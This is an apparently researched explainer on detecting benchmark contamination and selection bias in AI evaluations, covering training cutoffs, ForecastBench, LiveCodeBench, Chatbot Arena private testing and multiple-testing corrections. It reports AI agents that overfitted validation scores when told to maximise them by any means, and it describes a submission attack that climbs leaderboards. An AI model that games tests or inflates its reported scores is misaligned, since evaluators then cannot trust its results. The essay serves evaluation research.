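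The models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, even though the earlier papers had probably been in their training data. Averaged over the eight models and two subjects, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all the models answered the same questions, but there is still no sign of a general drop.

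Zhang and colleagues also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five key terms from each paper's abstract. On 400 of the same papers, all three models they tested scored lower on those from after the cutoff, by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. With 2,000 blanks split evenly between the two periods, the standard error of each difference is at least 2 points, so none of these drops is convincing alone. Three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier benchmark, had drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

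A similar contrast appeared on LiveCodeBench. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing the wording, variable names and test values but not the method needed to solve them. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had clear drops in scores after their cutoffs on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones. This is better evidence of leakage than the original drop alone, because if the later problems had been harder, their rewritten versions should have been harder too.

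Rewriting reduced the drop less on multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0, as one would expect if most of the drop came from the model not knowing about recent events.

To find out why rewriting has this effect, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given training document counted for slightly more. They chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and mixed them into a sample of 10,000 training documents. The source paper was the most influential document in 77.5% of cases for the fill-in-the-blank questions and in 17.5% for the reasoning questions. Even 17.5% is far above the one in 10,000 expected by chance, so the papers were still relevant to the reasoning questions.

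A model can therefore have trained on every source paper and still have a flat profile. Zhang and colleagues stress that they don't take the lack of a drop to mean there was no contamination. Training on the papers may have helped little with the reasoning questions, in which case the scores are roughly accurate despite the exposure. Or the questions from later papers may have been easier, which would have hidden a real benefit from training on the earlier ones. The profile alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

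### How much is a partial memory worth?

A model that has seen text about an outcome may not remember it clearly. Zhang and Stadie describe such a forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast *P*₀ and the true outcome *Y*:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*₀ + *wY*

The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if leaked information gives it the outcome.

1. Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*P*₀ − *Y*), so the leak shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*.
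2. Squaring gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, where *b*₀ = (*P*₀ − *Y*)² is the honest Brier score.
3. The improvement is *b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, which simplifies to *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

At *w* = 0.5 the improvement is 0.5 × 1.5 × *b*₀, or 75% of the gain from full leakage (*w* = 1). Suppose the forecast without leakage is 40% and the event happens, giving a Brier score of 0.36. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, a gain of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full gain, so weak leakage can still distort a forecasting test substantially.

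The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. If the model would have forecast 90% without the leak and the event happened, knowing the outcome improves the score by at most 0.01. A tester who knows only that 10% of the questions leaked therefore knows little about the effect on the average score, because it depends on which questions leaked.

The bonus for partial memory comes from squaring the error, so it doesn't apply to tasks that a model either passes or fails. If the model can solve a problem without recall with probability *p*₀ and recalls a solution with probability *w*, its success rate rises by *w*(1 − *p*₀), so halving *w* halves the gain. The formula also assumes that leaked information always helps, although a model could remember a false report.

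### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Comparing scores on questions from just before and just after the cutoff can separate the effect of leakage from that of recency. A model's knowledge goes stale gradually, so it should be about equally well informed about the week before its cutoff and the week after, but it can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff. If the score without leakage would change smoothly over time, any sudden worsening at the cutoff must come from leakage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

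The method requires an exact cutoff date, which developers don't always provide. It also assumes that nothing else changes at that date, such as the source of the questions. And it measures leakage only near the cutoff. A model may remember events from a year earlier much better, since people had longer to write about them before the training data ended. The scarcity of text about the last few weeks also makes the drop smaller. The drop is smaller too when an outcome was almost certain before the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, because the model can predict it without leakage even if it happens after the cutoff.

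There are rarely enough questions within a week of the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used questions from 90 days on each side of it for forecasting and 160 for programming, and subtracted other models' scores to remove the effect of changes in difficulty. A good check is to repeat the calculation at dates that are not training cutoffs. Jumps there show how large a result the method can produce by chance.

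### Comparing with a clean model

Another option is to compare the change in the tested model's score with the change in the score of a clean model, one that cannot have seen any of the answers. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates leakage over the whole period before the cutoff. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 across its cutoff, while the clean model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.03 cannot be leakage, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.02 of the tested model's 0.05 change. Adding that to 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.17 for the earlier period.

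The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the clean model's score changes by as much as the tested model's would without leakage. The two models can differ in skill, because the method compares only the changes in their scores. A model with a much earlier cutoff is clean, but all the questions may come so long after that cutoff that its knowledge is about equally out of date for every one. Its score then hardly changes, and the leakage estimate wrongly includes the part of the tested model's drop that comes from its knowledge being less recent for later questions.

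*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast the number of Google searches for various terms before and after June 2024, the cutoff of two language models. After that date, the forecast error rose by about 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3. It rose by less than 2% for two models that forecast from past numbers alone and had not trained on the test data, so the later numbers were probably not much harder to predict. But these number-only models don't use knowledge of current events, so the comparison can't show how much a language model's forecasts worsen as its knowledge gets old. The 12% to 15% increases could come from leakage, outdated knowledge or both.

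A reworded version of each item can serve as a reference instead of a clean model. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original and paraphrased items, and calibrated the difference on models that had trained on a known amount of test data. It concluded that contamination mostly raises all models' scores together and rarely changes their order. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found more reordering on forecasting questions. The rank correlation between the models' order on all 208 questions and on 94 clean ones was only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. But a ranking based on 94 questions is noisy, so leakage may explain only part of the change in order.

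### A test with planted answers

The two methods are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows the true amount of leakage. Zhang and Stadie therefore added leakage deliberately. They continued training an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, in two versions, or twins. Both twins trained on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One twin's articles stated the outcomes. The other twin trained on the same articles with the outcomes removed, so it gained the same background knowledge without the answers. The number of copies of each article varied at random from 0 to 64.

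For questions with no articles, the twins did equally well. One copy improved the informed twin's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. As the formula predicted, the gain was larger when outcomes were more surprising. With 64 copies, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions because the model used the leaked answers less there, with a *w* of only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier questions.

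Zhang and Stadie then looked for a jump at the date when the planted outcomes ended. They found one of 0.052 in the informed twin and 0.012 in the other. The informed twin's jump was in the right place but about twice the true average gain of 0.024. One likely reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed twin learned to answer "no" more often. This had little effect on its score before that date, but 36% of the later questions resolved as "yes", and on those its score got worse. The jump therefore combined a better score before the date with a worse one after it. A jump in an ordinary model could likewise overstate how much leakage raised its earlier score. Leaks in ordinary training data are more scattered, so this side effect is probably smaller.

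This experiment used one model and a short extra round of training. Zhang and Stadie got evidence from a full training run by reanalysing the Hubble models, whose developers had inserted benchmark questions into the training data a known number of times. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by 40.

### Jumps on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie next applied the jump method to the published results for LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to models with cutoffs in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. For each model they also tried five other dates, including the other model's cutoff, and found no significant jump at any of them.

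This supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-4o had memorised some older problems. The estimate for GPT-4o stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points when Zhang and Stadie changed the length of the period around the cutoff, but it was significant only for periods of at least 160 days on each side. The result for Claude is less certain because, after an adjustment for problem difficulty, its jump was 7.9 points with an interval that just included zero.

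Four newer models had no clear jump of this kind. The estimates were close to zero for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, and 5.1 points for a version of DeepSeek-V3, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. GPT-5's estimate was significantly negative, at −11.9 points, and leakage cannot explain a negative result of that size. The comparison models had probably improved more than GPT-5 on recent problems, which would violate the method's assumption.

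Zhang and Stadie also tried to estimate how much leakage had raised GPT-4o's score on all the older problems, but could not get a stable answer. The correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on how they extended the trend without leakage backwards. The 9-point jump therefore applies only to problems from around October 2023, and a tester shouldn't subtract it from the model's overall score.

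### Jumps on ForecastBench

Zhang and Stadie used 1,646 ForecastBench questions to look for jumps at the training cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, comparing them with two models that have January 2026 cutoffs. The estimates ranged from −0.051 to 0.034, and none was significant.

How reassuring this is depends on the smallest leakage the test could reliably have found. By a common rule, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. That limit ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5.5 to 0.111 for Kimi K2.6. The planted answers, which included up to 64 copies of an article about each question, produced a jump of 0.052. The test would probably have found a jump of that size in GPT-5.5, but it could easily have missed one in the other three models, whose limits were 0.077 or higher.

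The comparison with a clean model gave similar results. Five models had scored higher on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060, though only one of these gaps was significant. Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the clean model because its cutoff was September 2024 and its results on later questions closely matched those of Qwen3.5, the main model tested. After they subtracted GPT-5's change, none of the five estimates was significantly above zero, and two were significantly below it. The detection limits were 0.046 to 0.098, so the test could have missed smaller effects. When they deliberately chose a poor comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3.5's estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055. July 2025 fell inside the training period of at least two of the models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3, so any leakage that raised their scores equally on both sides of that date would have cancelled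 out.

GPT-5.5 was the one exception. In a more sensitive test, Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The archived forecasts cannot contain leakage because they were submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after (interval 0.057 to 0.124).

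This result calls for caution for several reasons. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. The method found a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, although no training data ended then, and false jumps in related checks reached 0.048. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier, a single leak ending in December should still have produced a jump of 0.042. They measured −0.017, but with only 18 questions from before the new date. The less sensitive test had given 0.034 for the same model and date, which is compatible with zero. That estimate may be too low, because the comparison models had later cutoffs and could have memorised the same outcomes.

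The jump of 0.078 is still larger than any of the false jumps, and it appeared where the developer's documentation puts the cutoff. This is reasonably good evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes from late 2025. The size of the gain from remembering them is much less certain, especially since the jump in the planted experiment was twice the true gain.

### What a flat line, a slope and a jump support

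Flat scores across the cutoff can rule out only a leak that is large compared with the margin of error and isn't masked by a change in difficulty. They are stronger evidence against a leak if a clean model's scores are also flat on the same items, because it is then less likely that the older questions are harder and mask a leak. If a language model wrote the questions from older documents, flat scores are weak evidence about whether those documents were in the training data.

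A gradual decline is weak evidence of leakage by itself, because recency alone would cause one. It doesn't rule leakage out, because a model's memory of outcomes may also fade gradually as the text about them gets scarcer towards the cutoff. The decline is still useful to someone choosing a forecasting model, because it indicates how quickly the model's forecasts will get worse after release.

A sharp jump is good evidence of leakage if it occurs at the model's own cutoff and no jump of similar size appears at other dates or in clean models. Such a jump casts doubt on the model's scores for older items and on any as-of test that uses those items. But it also suggests that the documented cutoff is about right and that the model's memory of the answers largely ends there, as a post-cutoff test requires.

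## What selection effects remain when every test item is new?

Choices a developer made before a test item existed cannot bias scores on it, because they cannot have depended on the item, but choices people make after seeing those scores still can. If a developer tries several versions of a model on yesterday's contest and reports the best score, that score can be inflated even if no version was trained on anything like the contest.

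### Before and after the scores come in

A developer can try 1,000 prompts on last year's mathematics contest and run the best one once on this year's without inflating this year's score. This year's contest then serves the same purpose as a held-back period in finance. But if the developer tries 20 prompts on this year's problems and publishes the best result, that score is probably too high, even though the problems are new.

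A developer can also select using other teams' scores. Someone who reads that a prompt did well for other teams on a new contest, and then uses it on the same contest, benefits from their trials without running any.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested this rule on a small scale in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and tried 30 random combinations of training settings at a time. They picked the best combination once by its accuracy on the test images and once by its accuracy on a separate set of images. Picking on the test images raised the test score by about 0.1 percentage points. The two choices did about equally well on 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected later. The rule predicts this result, but such a small difference would be hard to detect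 with so few images.

When the researchers used the 2,000 new photographs to pick the settings, the score on those same photographs rose by about 0.4 points. The bias came back even though the photographs were new, and it was larger than before, probably because the set was smaller.

The rule also suggests that scores drop on new tests partly because developers tuned their models on old ones. Balunovic and colleagues count tuning a model on an old contest as contamination, along with training on its problems. Some of the inflation in 2024 AIME scores could come from developers choosing checkpoints and settings that did well on those problems, though memorised answers are the obvious explanation.

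### Choices that bring the bias back

| Choice made after seeing scores | How it can raise the published score | Who knows the number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer releases whichever saved version scored highest | Only the developer |
| Prompt | The tester rewords the instructions until the score improves | Only the tester, unless the report lists every prompt |
| Tools | The tester tries the model with and without a code interpreter or web search | Readers, if every combination has its own entry |
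| Sampling settings | The tester varies the randomness of the answers or the time the model spends reasoning | Readers, if every setting has its own entry |
| Best run | The tester repeats the whole test and reports the highest run | Only the tester |
| Date window | The tester starts the test period in the month that suits the model | Only the tester, but anyone can try other windows if the results for each item are public |
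| Excluded items | The tester looks for faulty questions only among those the model got wrong | Readers, if the tester lists the exclusions and the reasons |
| Benchmark | The developer publishes only the tests on which the model did well | Only the developer, although readers may notice a missing test |

Some of these choices have large effects. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) reviews evidence that rewording the instructions can change a model's score considerably. In one study it cites, small changes to a multiple-choice benchmark moved models up or down the rankings by eight places. It also cites a survey of 212 papers, of which only 20.7% controlled prompts and settings well enough to compare models fairly.

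An independent organiser can take most of these choices away from the developer. MathArena evaluates each model once per contest, so the developer cannot choose among several results. The organisers still choose to leave out contests that current models have nearly mastered, and they may rerun a model through a different provider if its answers look cut short. Such a rerun is reasonable, but it can favour the model because nobody reruns answers that look normal.

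### The best of twenty configurations

A developer tests 20 configurations once each on a new 30-item test, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of a single score is about 8.4 points. If the errors are independent, the formula for the best of *N* worthless strategies puts the highest score about 1.9 standard errors above the truth, or 16 points. The developer can expect to announce 86%. (An exact calculation, which allows for scores being whole numbers out of 30, gives 85%.)

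The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 20 configurations answer the same 30 questions. If the questions happen to suit the model, every configuration does well. The error of configuration *i* can be written as

errorᵢ = √ρ × *S* + √(1 − ρ) × *O*ᵢ

where *S* is the luck that all the configurations share, *O*ᵢ is the configuration's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Both kinds of luck have a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

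Since *S* is the same for all 20 configurations, it can't help one beat another. Picking the highest score therefore selects only for a high *O*, which is scaled by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, that factor is √0.25, or a half, so the expected excess falls from 16 points to 8.

Shared luck also matters when a developer chooses which test to publish. Different contests have different questions, so their scores share much less luck that would cancel out when they are compared. If a single configuration has a true solve rate of 70% on each of four 30-problem contests, its best score will be about 78% on average.

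In practice, some configurations are better than others. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between errors is still 0.75, the highest score will be almost 9 points above the group's average. Only about 1.6 of those points reflect a real difference in accuracy. The developer is right to release that configuration, but its score overstates its true accuracy. A rival who tests one configuration with a true accuracy of 75% would usually announce a lower score, despite having the better model.

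### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has an almost unlimited supply of new test items. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers use the votes to estimate a score for each model, based on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles with the lower-scored model, leaving ties aside. A model can hardly have memorised answers to requests people have just typed, but its developer can still choose between several versions after seeing their scores.

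Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had been doing this. They studied about two million battles between 243 models, and collected a further sample from January to March 2025 to look for models being tested under disguised names. In that period, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could withdraw a private variant without publishing its score. The conference version of the paper reports that one provider tested 27 variants and then published a single model, which ranked second.

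Singh and colleagues also submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to the live leaderboard under two names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different checkpoints of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The difference between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the leaderboard is faulty. But a developer could still benefit from chance differences of that size by keeping only the best score. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and keeping the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

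Estimates of the gain from many variants are less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and report about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures depend heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores, by the formula for the expected maximum, while 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27.

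Private testing also gives developers examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues raised their model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in a round of extra training from zero to 70%. This gain comes from training rather than selection. Like the gain from training on other mysteries in the same series, it can occur even when every test item is new.

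### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimates the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points.

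Part of the disagreement is about which gains to count. In the simulation the variants differ in true skill, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any larger rise in a score must come from real improvement. That is a fair defence of private testing, but not of publishing the score used to choose which variant to release. Even 11 points could matter where scores are close, as with the four models between 1052 and 1069.

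LMArena also denied that it had kept private testing secret or favoured large companies. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it said that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. In those rules, LMSYS (2024), which ran the leaderboard at the time, promised to release votes on models that never reached the leaderboard, but under the label "anonymous", so outsiders could not have used the label to count one company's attempts. Neither side is neutral, since many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

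One undisputed problem was that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was adding the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

The rules have changed since then, but not as much as Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked the operators to publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants tested at once, for example to three. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in September 2025 to tag the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also requires developers who get early access to the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested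 model is the one they will release.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple private variants, without specifying how many, and Arena reports the results only to the developer. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. Readers can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not whether it was the best of two variants or of 27.

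New votes reduce the bias because they arrive after the developer has chosen. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the old votes still count, which the policy does not specify. If they do, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000. If the operators used only votes from after the release, the bias would disappear immediately.

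The changelog also records choices that the operators made after seeing scores. In July 2026 they limited Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards. In September they changed how they measure whether a model responds well to correction, partly because needing fewer corrections did not count in the newest models' favor under the old measure. Both changes may well be improvements. Because the operators publish them, readers can at least check how much the rankings changed as a result.

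### Why did heavy reuse do so little harm to older benchmarks?

Experience in finance would suggest that the classic image benchmarks should have become useless long ago, because researchers spent years tuning their models on the same test images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. Fregonara and colleagues point out that this tuning is explicit in some widely used software. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks a model on the evaluation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint.

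In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection process as closely as they could. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed the same. If the leading models had ranked highly because of luck on the old images, they should have ranked lower on the new ones. The fall in accuracy seems to have come mostly from differences between the old and new images.

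Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found much the same on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. During a competition, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, on which Kaggle scores each entry only once. Comparing the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

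Test size explains much of this. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the measured accuracy of a model that is 94% accurate has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Even among 10,000 equally good models with independent errors, the top score would overstate accuracy by less than one point. The best models improved by far more than that over the years. In finance, five years of returns leave a standard error of about 0.45 in the annual Sharpe ratio, which is as large as the ratio itself for many respectable strategies.

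Models trained for the same benchmark also tend to make similar predictions, as Mania and colleagues showed in 2019. The models' errors are therefore highly correlated, which reduces the gain from picking the best model, as in the example of the 20 configurations.

Fregonara and colleagues saw a related effect within a single search for good settings. In 48% of their searches on CIFAR-10, choosing settings by their score on the test images gained nothing, nearly always because the same combination scored best on both sets of images. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of the searches it analysed, which came from several earlier studies.

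The gains were larger on smaller datasets. On MRPC, about 4,000 sentence pairs that a model has to classify as paraphrases or not, selecting on the test data raised scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points, roughly ten times the gain on CIFAR-10. The order of the eight models hardly changed, because the researchers had tuned all of them in the same way. Comparing a developer who tried 27 variants with another who tried one is much less safe. These gains are averages for a single search of 30 randomly chosen combinations. They might be larger for a person or an AI agent who learns from each score before choosing what to try next, or for many teams that use the same test for years.

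### Do the same reasons protect small new tests?

Tests made only of new items are small, so they mostly lack the protection against noise that a large test gives. At the same accuracy, the standard error on a contest of 30 problems is about 18 times that on a test of 10,000 items. Comparing models that make similar errors reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, but their errors would need a correlation of about 0.997 to fully offset the smaller test size.

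The Ladder method is meant to limit overfitting from repeated testing. It changes a competition's leaderboard only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, so entrants learn little from each attempt. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness in the method that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies why AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit so little. One copy of Anthropic's Claude developed models for eight tasks, guided by scores on a validation set. Another copy summarised the winning approach in a note of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third copy tried to rebuild the model from only the note and the training data, and largely matched the original's performance. The note held so little information that this success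 could hardly have depended on quirks of the validation data.

The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. These gains disappeared when another copy of the agent tried to reproduce them from a short note.

This reassuring result depends on the large validation sets, which had at least 5,000 examples. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. The researchers could then guarantee that a classifier's score was within 2.4 points of its true accuracy at the start and within 4.7 points by the seventh improvement. With 30 items, those margins would be about 31 and 61 points. Selection can also inflate scores on a small test even when the choice has a short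 description. Recording which of 20 prompts did best takes less than five bits, yet that choice added 8 to 16 points in the 30-item example.

Detailed feedback can make larger benchmarks vulnerable too. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four benchmarks for language models, including LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions. In their attack, the attacker submits many systems, each of which assigns every question at random to one of two existing models. Some score well by luck. The attacker combines these by majority vote, which gradually reveals which model happens to do better on which test questions.

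The trials compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker also saw the score on each task for any system that no earlier entry had matched on every task. After 2,048 submissions on LiveBench, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 76% of trials with overall scores alone and in 88% with task scores as well. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the shares were 49% and 95%.

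Allouah and Duchi also proved that a test can need far more items when it has separate criteria. For a leaderboard with one overall ranking, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight many criteria as they like, it grows with the square root, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the number of items needed by ten instead of two. Allouah and Duchi don't claim that ordinary developers do anything like their attack, and nobody could make thousands of submissions to a contest that the organisers run once, within days.

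A new contest limits selection effects mainly because few trials have been run on it. When MathArena tests a model soon after a contest, the developer has had little or no chance to choose a version by its score on those problems. A developer who runs the contest privately and announces the result may have tried one configuration or fifty, so the same score deserves more trust when MathArena reports it than when the developer does.

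Even in MathArena's table, the leader is the best of more than 50 models, so luck probably helped it. The effect is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models, but not compared with those among the leaders. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 scored about 0.5 points above the average of the top three. If those three models were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, we would expect the highest score to be about that far above their average by chance.

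## Which multiple-testing corrections carry over to AI evaluation?

Most of finance's corrections for multiple testing also work on AI test scores, with test items in place of trading days. They differ in the claims they support, the records they need and how many real improvements they reject. They correct only for selection and noise, so a score inflated by leaked answers can pass all of them.

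### What claim needs protecting?

A developer who names one model and one baseline before seeing any scores makes a single comparison, which needs no correction. Trying 20 configurations and reporting that the best one beats the baseline does require a correction. Claims about several models are harder to support because every part must be true. "These four models beat the baseline" is false if any one of them doesn't, and a complete ranking of 50 models includes a claim about each of 1,225 pairs.

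| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A model named in advance beats the baseline | An ordinary test on the items both models answered |
| The best of many configurations beats the baseline | Reality Check, superior predictive ability test, or a deflated score |
| Each model on a list beats the baseline | Holm or Romano–Wolf |
| Most models on a list beat the baseline | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Picking the top scorer finds a better-than-average configuration | Probability of backtest overfitting |
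| The whole ranking is right | Romano–Wolf applied to every pair |

Some decisions need no correction for multiple testing. A company that has to deploy one of 20 equally expensive configurations should usually take the top scorer, even if most of its lead is luck, because no other configuration has better evidence. Correction matters once the company publishes the winner's score or claims an improvement.

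### Three corrections for a list of p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the model is no better than the baseline. Suppose a tester compares five models with a baseline and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.40. Four are below the usual limit of 0.05. But if all five models were only as good as the baseline and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck 23% of the time.

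The Bonferroni method divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and accepts more results. As *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) describes, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

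Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.05/5. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
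| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Models accepted** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening. A team that tries 200 prompts to find a few worth retesting can tolerate some false positives, because the second test will remove most of them. A company that announces one winner has no second test to catch a false positive, so it should control the family-wise error rate.

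Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests, so they are stricter than necessary when results are closely related. Romano and Wolf point out that in the extreme case, where all the p-values are identical, a limit of 0.05 would be safe for every test. AI configurations answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes, so a method that measures how their scores vary together can be less strict.

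### Resampling test items instead of trading days

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) developed such a method for trading rules and economic forecasts. The method tests whether the best of many models beats a benchmark, resampling the data to estimate the effect of luck. On an AI test with 200 items and 20 configurations, it would work as follows.

1. For every item, score each configuration 1 if it was right and the baseline wrong, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 otherwise. The average is the configuration's lead. Note the largest lead.
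2. Draw 200 items at random from the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every configuration.
3. Recalculate each lead on the drawn items and subtract the original lead. What remains is luck. Note the largest of the 20 values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest value from step 3 is at least as high as the largest lead from step 1.

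Since every configuration gets the same items in each draw, the method picks up the correlations between them automatically.

White resamples blocks of consecutive periods because financial results from neighbouring days are often related. A block length of one gives the ordinary bootstrap, which suits unrelated test items. Items that share a template or a reading passage belong in one block because their results are often related too.

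Suppose the baseline scores 70%, the best of the 20 configurations scores 75%, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.75. Each configuration's lead over the baseline then has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the developer had tested only the best configuration, the p-value would be 0.015. Bonferroni multiplies it by 20, which gives 0.29. The Reality Check would give a lower value, about 0.14, because the 20 leads share a baseline and so tend to rise and fall together. To be significant at the 5% level, the winner would need a lead of about 6.0 points under the Reality Check and 6.4 under Bonferroni, compared with 3.8 for a configuration chosen in advance.

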